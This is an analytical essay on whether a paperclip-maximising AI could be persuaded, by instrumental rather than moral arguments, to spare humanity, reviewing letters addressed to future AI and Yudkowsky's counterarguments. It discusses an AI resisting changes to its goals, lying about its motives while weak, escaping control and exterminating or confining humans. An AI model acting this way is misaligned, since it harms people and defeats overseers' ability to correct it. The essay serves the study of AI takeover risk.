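# Can a goal-directed AI be persuaded to spare humans for its own reasons?

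## The paperclip maximiser and what an argument could change in it

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence that always picks the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips, and cares about nothing else. Writers on AI risk use it to show how a very capable machine could destroy humanity without any ill will. If such a machine had the power to kill everyone, could a person give it a reason not to? Moral appeals look hopeless, so people who take the question seriously mostly look for arguments that the machine would end up with more paperclips if it let humans live. Some think such an argument could work. Others think it fails because the machine can nearly always make more paperclips without humans, or that it works only if somebody else gives the machine something in return for sparing them.

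Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, introduced the example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in the goal system of a superintelligence, a machine that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Its top goal is therefore to make paperclips, and it starts turning first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* says the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and nobody has strong feelings about the product. A later note on the wiki reports that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had a different accident in mind, in which the designers gave the AI some other goal and its internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to humans. In both versions, any plea to the machine has to start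 from its goal of making paperclips.

Yudkowsky gave the best-known summary of the danger in a 2008 book chapter: the machine feels neither hatred nor love for people, but it has other uses for the matter in their bodies. In a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reprinted and answered, Yudkowsky similarly argued that leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost, measured in forgone paperclips. Caplan rejected Yudkowsky's overall conclusion but agreed with this point.

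Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* describes an agent that, of any two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. The expected number is an average weighted by probability, so a plan with a one-in-ten chance of a million paperclips scores 100,000 and beats a plan that yields 90,000 for certain. In the fuller statement, the score is the number of paperclips times the seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe, and every further paperclip adds as much as the last.

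A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and the paperclip maximiser's only final goal is to make paperclips. An *instrumental reason* is a reason to do something because it serves a final goal the agent already has. In an example from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, a person who wants to stay dry has an instrumental reason to put up an umbrella. The reason disappears if the umbrella is full of holes or the person wants to get wet. An *instrumental appeal* is an argument that offers an agent only instrumental reasons.

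### Any goal, similar means

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) sets out the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any end. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, imagines an alien who credibly offers humanity a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips. Bostrom allows for small exceptions, since a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold a very complex goal. The thesis concerns which minds are possible and leaves open how easy they would be to build.

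The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue similar intermediate ones, because some things are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom's list includes survival, better thinking, better technology, more resources, and keeping the final goal intact. The last of these poses the most difficulty for persuasion, because an agent that wants paperclips has a reason to refuse a change of goal if it foresees that it would then make fewer of them. Bostrom writes in a footnote that humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources".

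Bostrom's argument for the frightening form of the convergence thesis requires that acquiring extreme amounts of resources *promotes* almost any goal. Sharadin argues that existing philosophical accounts of promotion don't support this. But that objection is about agents in general. For the paperclip maximiser, a plan that turns more matter into paperclips scores higher by definition, other things being equal.

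### Why a moral appeal gives it no reason

Suppose someone tells the machine that killing people is wrong and that they would suffer. The machine may well believe that they would suffer, but the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume explains in *Of the influencing motives of the will* why belief would not be enough. Reasoning discovers what causes what, but it cannot make anyone care about a causal connection "if both the causes and effects be indifferent to us". Hume therefore calls reason "the slave of the passions". On his view, someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on one finger has made no error of reasoning, and the same is true of a maximiser that would rather see the world destroyed than lose a paperclip.

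Hume does allow argument to change behaviour in two ways. It can show that a passion rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or that the chosen means will not achieve the end. Once the person sees the mistake, the behaviour changes without a struggle. For example, someone who wants a fruit for its excellent taste stops wanting it on learning that it has little taste. In both cases, the argument corrects a belief and leaves the person's basic wants unchanged.

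Bernard Williams (1981), in *Internal and external reasons*, gave a more careful version. On this view, a person has a reason to do something only if deliberation could lead them to it from their "subjective motivational set", which contains desires but also loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction. Williams calls such reasons *internal*. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin thinks he has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. He is wrong, though drinking it would make sense given his false belief.

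An *external* reason would apply to a person whatever their motives were. Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and deliberating from what he cares about would not lead him to enlist. Williams suspects that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else, such as that things would be better if Owen enlisted. He calls the suggestion that Owen is irrational to refuse "bluff".

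A person who makes a moral plea to the paperclip maximiser is in the position of Owen's family, but with less hope of success. Human motivational sets contain many things, and people know their own sets imperfectly. Imagination can also add a desire or remove one. Someone who tells a man that he has reason to take his medicine, although he denies any interest in his health, is often hoping that at some level he wants to be well. Much pleading between people relies on similar hopes. There is no such hope with the maximiser, because its motivational set is stipulated to contain only one thing. But Williams points out that an agent can have an internal reason without knowing it, because it is ignorant of some fact, and a person making an instrumental appeal tries to supply that fact.

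Plenty of philosophers reject this picture. For Kant, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Williams (1998) explains, knowing that something is the right thing to do is enough to supply a reason. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* describes other defenders of external reasons, who appeal to intuitions about particular cases or attack individual arguments for the internal view. The dispute matters less here than one might expect. If external reasons exist, the machine has a reason to spare humans and ignores it, and people may fairly criticise it for as long as they last. To predict what it will do, though, one has to know what moves it. Bostrom makes room for this possibility too: even if any fully rational agent would grasp the moral facts and act on them, a machine could plan superbly and lack whatever faculty that takes. (Whether great intelligence would in fact bring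 moral insight with it is a separate argument.)

Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion with an engineering argument in a 2008 post, *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. A mind is a physical system, so if one mind accepts an argument, an engineer could in principle build a near copy that rejects it. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a little grey man who climbs out from under a transistor at the right moment and flips the voltage. Every argument therefore fails to persuade at least one possible mind, and "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them. The post responds to people who imagine a ghost in the machine, a reasonable core that would read its own code, see that paperclips are silly, and reject the code.

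This claim establishes only that a sound moral argument is not guaranteed to persuade an AI, not that any particular AI would ignore one. The paperclip maximiser ignores moral arguments because the example stipulates that it does. The same reasoning covers arguments about paperclips, since an engineer could also build a mind that ignores those. But a maximiser that ignored good evidence about paperclips would make fewer of them, so a competent one has to take that evidence into account.

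### The sparing condition

An argument can therefore change only what the agent believes about how to get more paperclips. And because the agent chooses between plans, the belief that counts is a comparison. Write *K* for the number of paperclips it expects from its best plan that keeps humans alive, and *W* for the number it expects from its best plan that does not. The agent spares humans only if

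*K* > *W*

This is the *sparing condition*. Let *c* be the number of paperclips the agent forgoes by keeping humans alive, and let *b* be the number it gains because they are alive. Then *K* = *W* − *c* + *b*, so the condition is equivalent to *b* > *c*. Both *K* and *W* are the agent's own estimates, so a false argument would work as well as a true one if the agent believed it, just as the gin drinker really would drink the petrol. A high *K* also doesn't guarantee humans a life that anyone would want. The agent might forgo the fewest paperclips by keeping very few humans alive, in a small enclosure.

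Suppose a planet's resources would yield 1,000 paperclips under the best plan without humans. Keeping humans alive means leaving them a tenth of those resources, so the agent makes 900 paperclips from the rest. The humans work for it and make 60 more. *K* is 960 and *W* is 1,000, so the agent kills them. The humans were telling the truth when they offered 60 paperclips, but the agent's own machines would have made 100 from the same resources.

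It is easy to compare a plan with doing nothing when it should be compared with the best alternative. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this mistake with a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco. The ticket would get you there, which staying at home would not, but another seller is asking $400. Similarly, trading with humans can produce more paperclips than doing nothing, yet fewer than turning the humans' matter into better machinery. Yudkowsky's main argument against instrumental appeals is that a better plan of this kind nearly always exists. A companion entry, Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way*, compares the temptation to make such appeals to an employee's temptation to explain to the boss why a raise would be good for the company.

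*K* also has to stay above *W* at every point where the agent could still choose otherwise. A chess program seems protective of its pawns while protecting them helps it win, but it gives one up as soon as a sacrifice offers a better chance of checkmate. Arbital uses this comparison for instrumental strategies in general. Bostrom writes that a machine might promote human welfare because that served its goal, but once it expected more from destroying humans, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn".

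Five kinds of reason could in principle persuade the paperclip maximiser to spare humans. Each row below changes only one thing in the invented case.

| What changes | *K* | *W* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 960 | 1,000 | Humans die |
| Low cost: humans need a twentieth of the resources and still make 60 paperclips | 1,010 | 1,000 | Humans live |
| Usefulness: humans make 110 paperclips | 1,010 | 1,000 | Humans live |
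| Fear of others: a 5% chance that a stronger party destroys all the paperclips if the agent kills humans | 960 | 950 | Humans live |
| Reward from others: a 10% chance that someone adds 500 paperclips if the agent spares humans | 1,010 | 1,000 | Humans live |
| Doubt about the goal: a 5% chance that the agent is making the wrong thing, and only living humans could put it right | 960 | 950 | Humans live |

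The real quantities might be many orders of magnitude larger or smaller than these. Arguments from fear and from reward both depend on someone other than the humans making them. Bostrom concedes that the agent might have rivals or live in a simulation run by another superintelligence, and that these possibilities complicate its reasons in ways nobody fully understands. Doubt about the goal fits the example poorly, because it is relevant only to an agent that is unsure whether it wants paperclips or what a paperclip is. Williams allows that an agent may be ignorant of part of its own motivational set. If such an agent is mistaken about its goal, killing the only people who could correct the mistake would be hard to undo.

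The agent would not spare the humans just because they use little matter. If they made none of the 60 paperclips and used only one paperclip's worth of matter, sparing them would still leave the agent one paperclip short. It would decide against them because it counts every paperclip the same.

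## The case for pleading: letters written to a future AI

Several people have written letters asking a future AI not to kill everyone, and most appeal to what the AI might want for itself. *Beyond AI* (2007), a popular book by the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, opens with an early example. Hall asks the machine to keep the "clunky, preliminary, primitive consciences" that people have given it, at least until it is wise enough to develop a better one. Hall thinks people are barely moral themselves, so a crude conscience is the best they can build. Hall also gives the machine a selfish reason to keep it, since a conscience will help it cooperate with other AIs. In the same year, Rolf Nelson proposed deterring a hostile AI by making it suspect that it lives in a simulation. Most later letters borrow this idea.

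A much shorter letter, beginning "Dear paperclipper", appeared as a comment on a post on the online forum LessWrong about "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", a 2010 article by the philosopher David Chalmers. The commenter warned the machine that humans and aliens would fight any attempt to turn everything into paperclips. They suggested that it postpone its plans a little and work with humans to create a new universe, where it could make infinitely many paperclips without anyone objecting. The commenter admitted that this was probably wishful thinking. Other readers replied that a machine that arrived before humanity reached the stars could probably wipe everyone out quickly, and would then have no reason to compromise. They added that until it was that strong, it would benefit from diplomacy, including lying about its motives.

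Alexey Turchin entered *Message to Any Future AI* (2017) for an AI alignment prize and kept expanding it afterward. The 2021 revision gives around 40 arguments for sparing humans and only one line of emotional appeal, which asks the AI to be benevolent and not to kill us. In March 2023 the economist James D. Miller, with Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander F. Miller, published *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a shorter letter for a wider audience. Chakrabarti (2025) revised that letter as *Epistle to the Successor*, which asks the AI to spare the Earth's living environment as well as its people and says more about what humans have to offer.

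*Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* (Miller and Turchin, 2025) is a letter to a paperclip maximiser that the two suspect is already running our world as a simulation. They write that "we appeal not to morality but to instrumental value". They ask it to keep the simulation running and make humans cleverer, since a different kind of mind might notice the AI's blind spots. If it decides to switch them off anyway, they ask it to first explain its goals and briefly improve their minds so that they can write a better letter.

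A few letters don't argue from the AI's goals. *An open letter to future AI* (Byrne, 2025) mixes English with something like computer code and includes the line "All forms of intelligence are worth preserving and propagating."

### A young AI and forty arguments

Turchin writes mainly for a *young AI*, one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. He considers this the most dangerous kind, because it understands little, faces competitors and has reason to see humans as enemies, but it may also be the easiest to influence. He expects any AI that wants to improve itself to read about self-improving AI long before it reads about unrelated subjects. Much of that literature describes AIs that deceive their owners, escape and take over the world, and a young AI might mistake these descriptions for advice. A superintelligence could work out every argument in the message on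 its own, but perhaps only after it had acted.

Some of the arguments work only on an AI that is still weak. Such an AI needs people to run the power stations, so its computers would stop if it killed everyone. By the time it has bodies that need no human help (Turchin imagines a cloud of tiny robots somewhere in the ocean), human weapons can no longer reach it. Turchin concludes that an AI would have little or no time in which killing everyone would be both safe for it and useful as self-defence.

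Miller and colleagues tell the AI that they cannot predict its goals, how it makes decisions or which other powerful agents exist, so they include reasons for many possible readers. One passage is for an AI that isn't sentient. Another is for an AI that believes it shares human values but still wants to exterminate humanity, and suggests that the AI check for a dropped minus sign. Only some of these passages could persuade a paperclip maximiser. Turchin concedes that many of the arguments in the *Message* are weak but collects them anyway, "hoping that at least one will work".

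Turchin puts the chance that this message, or a more sophisticated one, would make an unsafe AI safer at around 1%. It is a last line of defence, for use after people have failed to prevent the AI, align it, catch it misbehaving or confine it. Chakrabarti calls the exercise probably quixotic, though perhaps a little more dignified than doing nothing. Miller (2023) has more faith in the underlying idea. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* gives humanity a 10% to 40% chance of survival and suggests that its best hope is that even an unaligned superintelligence might see a practical benefit in keeping people around. That estimate covers survival by any route, so it is weak evidence of whether letters help.

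### When weak arguments add up

Suppose each of forty arguments has a 1% chance of being enough to persuade the AI. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that the AI ignores every argument that relies on a small probability of a huge payoff, and that if it does listen, each of the forty arguments has a 10% chance of succeeding. Each argument still has a 1% chance overall, but the probability that at least one succeeds is now just under 10%, and adding another thousand arguments could not raise it above 10%.

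The second case is closer to Turchin's message. Turchin says most of the forty arguments resemble Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. An AI that rejected such reasoning would reject most of the arguments at once. Turchin names other conditions that would defeat nearly the whole message, such as creators who tightly control the AI's thinking, or an AI that wrongly believes it is already benevolent. The estimate of 1% is consistent with this, since forty independent arguments with a combined chance of 1% would each have a chance of about one in 4,000.

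A paperclip maximiser would add up the value of all the arguments, though, and Turchin appeals to this sum as well. Suppose keeping humans alive means making 100 fewer paperclips, and each of the forty arguments describes a different 1% chance of gaining 300. Each argument is then worth only 3 paperclips, but together they are worth 120, which is enough for the AI to spare the humans. The expected gains add up whether or not the chances are statistically independent, as long as the gains are different. If ten of the arguments describe the same reward in different words, nine of them drop out and the total falls to 93, which is too little to keep the humans alive.

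Reasons for killing humans count too, and seven equally weak ones would bring the total from 120 down to 99, again too low to justify sparing humanity. Such reasons are easy to invent. A counter-letter to the 2023 appeal turned many of its questions around: if aliens might judge an AI by how it treated its makers, they might also judge humans by how they treated their AIs. Anyone writing in favour of humanity will find more arguments for it than against it, and a sensible reader would allow for that.

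Turchin expected this objection, since people have long argued against Pascal's wager that for every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who punishes it. He answers that the two sides are not symmetrical here, because an AI that spares humans can still kill them later if it finds a good reason to, but an AI that has killed them cannot undo that.

### Killing is final and sparing is not

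The first reason Miller and colleagues give is *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open because one may learn something later. An AI that plans to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now, and some of what it learns might make living humans useful to it. If it has already killed them, it will have to do without them or use resources to bring them back. Turchin concludes from the same idea that the AI should put off every irreversible act until it has finished improving itself and has completely explored the universe. By this standard, allowing even one person to die is a mistake because it destroys information.

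For example, suppose again that a planet's resources would yield 1,000 paperclips without humans, and that humans need a tenth of those resources. This time the humans make no paperclips, but there is a 5% chance that the agent will discover, a century from now, a use for living humans worth 400 paperclips. The agent can kill them now, or wait until the century has passed and then decide. If it waits and then kills them, it gets only 90 paperclips from their share of the resources instead of 100, because it started late.

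| Plan | If humans prove useful (5%) | If they don't (95%) | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone now | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Keep humans for good | 1,300 | 900 | 920 |
| Wait a century, then decide | 1,300 | 990 | 1,005.5 |

If the agent could not change its decision later, it would kill everyone, because keeping humans permanently would leave it with 80 fewer paperclips on average. It spares them for the first century only because it can kill them afterwards.

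The general rule is short. Let *q* be the chance that humans prove useful, *V* what they would then be worth, *R* what their resources are worth now, and *d* what the agent loses by using those resources late. Waiting beats killing at once if

*q*(*V* − *R*) > (1 − *q*)*d*

The left side is what the agent expects to gain from having kept useful humans, and the right side is what it expects to lose from having kept useless ones. In the example these are 15 and 9.5 paperclips, so waiting wins by 5.5. If *V* is smaller than *R*, the left side is negative and waiting is never the better choice, however much the agent still has to learn. The number of futures that stay open doesn't appear in the formula. So Turchin's warning that killing humanity would eliminate half of the AI's possible options gives it a reason to wait only if some of those options are worth taking.

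Small changes to the example also reverse its result. If the delay loses 20 paperclips instead of 10, waiting yields 996 and the agent kills everyone immediately. A small danger from the humans has a similar effect. *But why would the AI kill us?* warns that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten the first. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humans use their century to build a rival that takes everything. The expected yield of waiting then drops to about 995. A rival would also undermine Turchin's asymmetry, because an agent that had lost the planet could no longer go back and choose the other plan. The agent might guard the humans closely instead, but that would also use resources.

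### What happens when the agent has learned enough

Even where waiting is the better choice, the humans in the table have a 95% chance of dying after a century. One reader of the 2023 appeal made this point by replying as a "squiggle maximizer", a version of the paperclip maximiser that makes meaningless little shapes instead of paperclips. The imagined AI partly accepts the argument. It says it will probably keep humans in some form for now, since keeping them takes few resources and they might help. But its first priority is to work out the best strategy, and once it has, it will no longer be unsure about them. It tells the letter writers not to expect its present uncertainty to save them for long, unless they have a more concrete reason to think living humans would produce more squiggles.

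The rule for waiting leads to the same conclusion. With the numbers above, the agent no longer gains by waiting once *q* falls below about 3.2%. Suppose it spends a decade studying humans and finds no use for them. If its estimate of *q* drops from 5% to 3%, it has no reason to wait the remaining ninety years. It might instead find a use, and then the humans are safe for as long as the use lasts. But the use itself would then be protecting them, and a letter writer who could name it in advance would have a much better argument than option value.

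Turchin's wish for the AI to wait until it has explored the whole universe would, if granted, protect humanity for an enormously long time. But to settle one question about humans, the AI only has to learn enough that further study would be unlikely to change its decision. It could also learn faster by experimenting on humans or simulating them.

Turchin gives another reason to delay the decision. Working through all forty arguments would take a lot of computation, including models of other AIs and of the universe, and a young AI has little to spare. It might do better to leave humans alone and return to the question when it is the size of a galaxy and can spare the computation easily. This seems a fair point about a young AI with many urgent things to do, but it only postpones the answer, because a galaxy-sized maximiser would eventually consider the question.

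Turchin recognizes that humans need protection at every stage. The *Message* adds up their value to the AI (for example, in pleasing the owners of a simulation or as parties to bargains), subtracts what the AI would gain by using their atoms and habitat and removing the risk they pose, and requires the result to stay above zero at all times. This is the sparing condition, *b* > *c*, applied at every moment. Turchin argues that *b* and *c* both shrink as the AI spreads through space and that *b* always stays larger. But the *Message* asserts this without deriving it, and option value seems the part of *b* most likely to run out.

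### Frozen brains and a few thousand people

The agent can hedge its bets with fewer resources, in a way the letter writers themselves describe. If the AI must kill humanity, Turchin asks it to do so reversibly, by freezing people's brains or at least scanning them and storing the results. It could then recreate humans when matter is less scarce. Turchin estimates that a few milligrams of suitable material could hold the information, and that keeping a small group of people alive would take one space base of a few thousand tons or less. Miller and colleagues similarly ask an AI determined to kill everyone to first make sure it could bring them back.

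These requests make sense as a last resort, but they also give the agent a fourth plan. Say that it kills everyone now and stores records at a cost of one paperclip. If it later finds the use worth 400 paperclips, it pays 150 to recreate the humans and give them somewhere to live. Its expected total is

999 + 0.05 × (400 − 150) = 1,011.5

Killing humans and resurrecting them if needed beats waiting by 6 paperclips. Miller and colleagues ask the AI whether it is sure that keeping humans would lose it more paperclips than killing and resurrecting them. In this example it would, by a wide margin. Resurrection could use as many as 270 paperclips before waiting became the better plan, because the agent resurrects humans only in the one case in twenty where it turns out to need them, while waiting loses paperclips to the delay in the other nineteen.

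The counter-letter makes the same objection without the arithmetic. Its author complains that the appeal gives no figures for its claim that recreating people would take more resources than keeping them, and doubts the claim, given what it takes to support nearly eight billion people. A few thousand three-toed sloths would be enough to conserve the species, and the author recommends keeping a similar number of humans in a space habitat, where the AI could cut off their air if they caused trouble. They would be too few and too closely watched to build a rival AI, which also removes most of the danger of waiting. The author expects the captives to be unhappy for a few generations.

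This is a bad result for the people making the plea. Turchin lists freedom, a surviving civilisation and cures for ageing and disease among the things even a minimally good future would include, and a vault of frozen brains provides none of them. One reader of the 2023 appeal worried that arguments of this kind might lead to something worse, saving humanity from extinction but leaving people with lives not worth living. The letter writers want the AI to keep human civilisation going, but its option value gives the AI a reason to keep only what it might need later, in whatever working form uses the fewest resources.

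To show that keeping only records or a small sample of humans would not work, the letter writers have to find something that only large numbers of living people could give the agent. Miller and colleagues offer two candidates. They warn that resurrected humans would be much less inclined to trust the AI that had killed them, and that aliens might be able to tell recreated humans from original ones. If that cut the value of the recreated humans from 400 paperclips to 200, the plan with records would yield 1,001.5, and waiting would again be the better choice.

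Chakrabarti argues that among billions of people, a few may produce insights or works of art far outside anything seen before, while the rest sustain the civilisation and gene pool that make those few possible. A few thousand captives would probably produce hardly any such insights or works. The argument works only if the agent couldn't get the insights with fewer resources from its own machines.

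## The case against: a plan without humans usually yields more

Yudkowsky thinks the agent's own machines would nearly always do better in that comparison. The Arbital entry on getting more paperclips answers an argument much like Chakrabarti's, that the agent should let humans live and gather more experience because their varied lives might lead them to make a useful suggestion. This plan would produce some paperclips, but the agent could get more by taking every human brain apart, storing the information, and simulating a much larger variety of minds in a much larger variety of situations. Yudkowsky makes the same argument about offers of trade.

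For any plan that spares humans and yields some paperclips, there is generally a harsher one that yields more. The agent keeps searching until it finds the harsher plan, because it isn't looking for a reason to be kind. Someone writing a letter to persuade the agent is looking for such a reason, and stops searching after finding a plan that keeps people alive and makes a decent number of paperclips.

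Yudkowsky suggests testing arguments for sparing humans by imagining the most paperclips an agent could make by simply converting every galaxy within reach, then asking how a plan that spares humans could produce more. This test catches many bad arguments, but it makes sparing humans look worse than it is. An agent could spare one planet and convert everything else, so the two totals might be almost equal, and humans would only have to make up a small difference.

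### A time machine that makes paperclips

Yudkowsky also asks readers to forget that there is a mind to persuade, and to imagine a time machine that always emits whichever electromagnetic pulses lead to the most paperclips in the future. Nobody would try to persuade such a machine. Whether humans survive depends on which pulses actually lead to the most paperclips. Those pulses could still leave humans alive, for instance if aliens would otherwise smash the paperclips.

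The time machine's output depends on what will actually happen, while a paperclip maximiser has to act on estimates. This matters to the letter writers because option value doesn't apply to the time machine. In the earlier example, there was a 5% chance that humans would prove useful after a century, and an agent that couldn't tell in advance did best to wait. If humans were going to prove useless, the machine's pulses would kill everyone on the first day. The time machine shows whether humans are worth keeping in the end, but an uncertain agent might keep them for a while even if they aren't.

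### Biologists and the restrained fox

Yudkowsky recommends evolutionary biology as training against wishful arguments. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes how Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee, J. L. Brereton and other biologists before 1966 believed that predators would limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. But foxes that breed freely have more cubs, and those cubs eat the rabbits that restrained foxes leave. Defenders of the idea appealed to group selection, arguing that if foxes live in mostly isolated groups, the restrained groups should survive famines more often and send out more colonists.

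Yudkowsky calls this "possible but very difficult". Restraint spreads only if

*C*/*B* < *F*

where *C* is what restraint costs the fox, *B* is what it gains for a neighbour, and *F* is the average relatedness between a fox and the neighbours who benefit. In a simulation that Yudkowsky cites, restraint cost an animal 3% of its fitness, fully restrained groups were twice as fit as fully selfish ones, each group had 25 members, and migrants from other groups replaced a fifth of the dead. Restrained and selfish animals then coexisted. Doubling either the group size or the cost was enough for the selfish ones to take over completely.

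The biologist Michael J. Wade later created the extreme conditions in a laboratory by repeatedly breeding from the flour beetle groups with the fewest adults. He also bred from the largest groups. According to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, the groups bred for small size averaged 20 beetles after nine rounds, and those bred for large size averaged 178. Yudkowsky says the adults in the small groups had evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than to show restraint. The earlier biologists never predicted this because they started with an outcome they found beautiful and then looked for a reason nature would produce it.

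The beetles are a good example of a harsh solution that someone hoping for a kind one would miss. But the same history contains exceptions. Natural selection can favour an animal that lays four big eggs instead of eight small ones, if more of its young then survive. Yudkowsky accepts that group selection later revived in a different form, and that evolved enforcement mechanisms "change the game entirely". The AI equivalent would be an outside party that punishes whoever kills humans. Ronnie Z. Hawkins describes the common view that George Williams demolished Wynne-Edwards's theory in 1966, but adds that Stephen Jay Gould did not quite share it. The biologists' mistake is evidence about how people reason when they want a particular answer, and hardly any about how to make paperclips.

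### Asking for a pay rise

Yudkowsky compares the letter writers to an employee who wants a pay rise. When the boss wonders whether the company would do even better to buy computer equipment, the employee immediately starts to believe that computers are overrated and that salaries matter far more. Yudkowsky thinks letter writers do the same when someone suggests a harsher plan, and he cites the biologist Robert Trivers's observation that people who deceive others often begin by deceiving themselves. The employee finds out that the argument failed when the boss says no, but no paperclip maximiser exists yet to reject the letters, so their writers can go on believing in them.

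Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* that the habit evolved because people argue more persuasively for what they honestly believe. They therefore came to believe that other people's goals require doing things the way they themselves prefer. Some readers doubted this. Michael Vassar asked for evidence and said that most people detect lies at about chance, in which case honest belief would give a persuader little advantage. The employee's bias is familiar even without the evolutionary explanation.

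A writer's motives can be a reason to recheck an argument, but they can't make it false. Yudkowsky makes the same point by saying that the Sun doesn't go dark because a stupid person says it is shining. People who expect doom can reason badly too, by thinking of one harsher plan and stopping before they work out its drawbacks. Another reader, Carl Shulman, suspected that a real maximiser might dismantle the universe in search of the "Dark Lords of the Matrix" or magic physics. Neither the letter writers nor people who imagine orderly paperclip factories would be likely to think of that first.

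### The premise that carries the weight

Yudkowsky's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The agent carries out whichever available plan it expects to yield the most paperclips.
2. It searches well enough to find any plan that a person could find, and many that nobody could.
3. For every plan that keeps humans alive, some available plan without humans yields more.
4. So the agent carries out a plan without humans.

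Premise 1 is the definition of a paperclip maximiser. Premise 2 describes a mature superintelligence. It might not hold for Turchin's young AI, which could miss a plan or lack the time to look for one. Nearly everything else depends on premise 3.

Yudkowsky's own wording is weaker, because he says only that there will "generally" be a better plan. Suppose there are a million kind plans and harsher plans beat 999,999 of them. If the last one beats every harsh plan, the agent chooses it and the humans live. Even if a harsher plan wins, it might keep some humans alive in miserable conditions. To reach premise 3, Yudkowsky needs a reason to think that even the best of the kind plans loses to a plan with no humans.

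The two Arbital examples suggest a reason, because both follow one recipe: take a kind plan, remove the humans, and give their resources to something that does their job better. Let *h* be the number of paperclips that humans contribute in the best kind plan, and *s* the number that a substitute would make from the same resources. Let *r* be what the agent loses in removing the humans, and *p* what it expects to lose because somebody else objects. The recipe produces a better plan if

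*s* − *r* − *p* > *h*

In the first invented case, humans made 60 paperclips, machines would have made 100 from the same resources, and *r* and *p* were both zero. The recipe gained 40 paperclips. Any of three changes would reverse the result:

- **No good substitute.** If machines could make only 50 paperclips from those resources, the agent would do better to keep the humans.
- **A high cost of removal.** If the humans fought back and destroyed machinery that would have made 45 paperclips, the agent would be left with 55, fewer than the humans would have made.
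- **An outside party who cares.** The 5% risk of retaliation in the earlier table would cost the agent 50 paperclips on average.

Nobody can deduce these quantities from the definition of a maximiser, so Premise 3 is an empirical generalisation. It is probably true for a mature superintelligence with no powerful neighbours. Humans did not evolve to make paperclips, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if a human body were the best use of its atoms for making them.

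In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) prove something close to premise 3 for a toy universe. They divide the universe into regions and assume that the agent doesn't care what happens in the region where humans live. In their main example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to get one unit of energy, which ruins that bit permanently, or use one unit to flip a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible outside the human region.

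Suppose the human region has four bits and there are four 0s elsewhere. If the agent leaves the humans alone, it has to burn two of the outside bits to flip the other two to 1s. If it burns the humans' bits instead, it can flip all four. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that whenever there are at least as many 0s outside as there are bits in the human region, every best strategy burns all the humans' bits or all but one. A little concern for humans does not help much. If the state of the human region affects the agent's score by at most the equivalent of 30 paperclips, and the region's resources would yield 40 more paperclips elsewhere, the agent still takes them.

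The proof is sound, but the toy universe leaves out all three exceptions. In it, burning a human bit gives the same energy as burning any other and has no side effects, and there are no other agents to object. The more general theorems show only that the agent will do something in the human region that brings in resources. Trade would count, and in the model the agent trades for as long as trading gains it more than force would.

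Benson-Tilsen and Soares use their result mainly against people who expect a powerful AI to ignore humanity because there is plenty of energy elsewhere. An agent can take that energy and the Earth's as well, so it would leave the Earth alone only if it would lose more by stripping it than it would gain. They find this implausible, since each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds on average about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter. Their argument seems strong against anyone who merely hopes that the AI will ignore the Earth, but it is weaker against a letter writer who can name something the agent would lose.

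### Agents whose desires nobody knows

Most letter writers don't know what their reader will want. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks how much anyone can predict about a superintelligence, called Sia, whose desires are unknown. A *world* is a complete way that things might turn out, and Sia's desires give each world a number. Gallow treats these numbers as random. Each has the same average, is as likely to fall above that average as below it, and is independent of the others. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected value. Gallow counts Sia as biased towards an act if the chance of choosing it from *n* options is greater than 1/*n*.

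For any two acts, such as killing everyone and sparing everyone, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. With more than two options, some biases appear, and the clearest is towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act might lead to many different worlds, its value is an average of many random numbers, which is usually middling. The value of an act with a certain outcome is a single random number, so such an act more often comes out best, and more often worst. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

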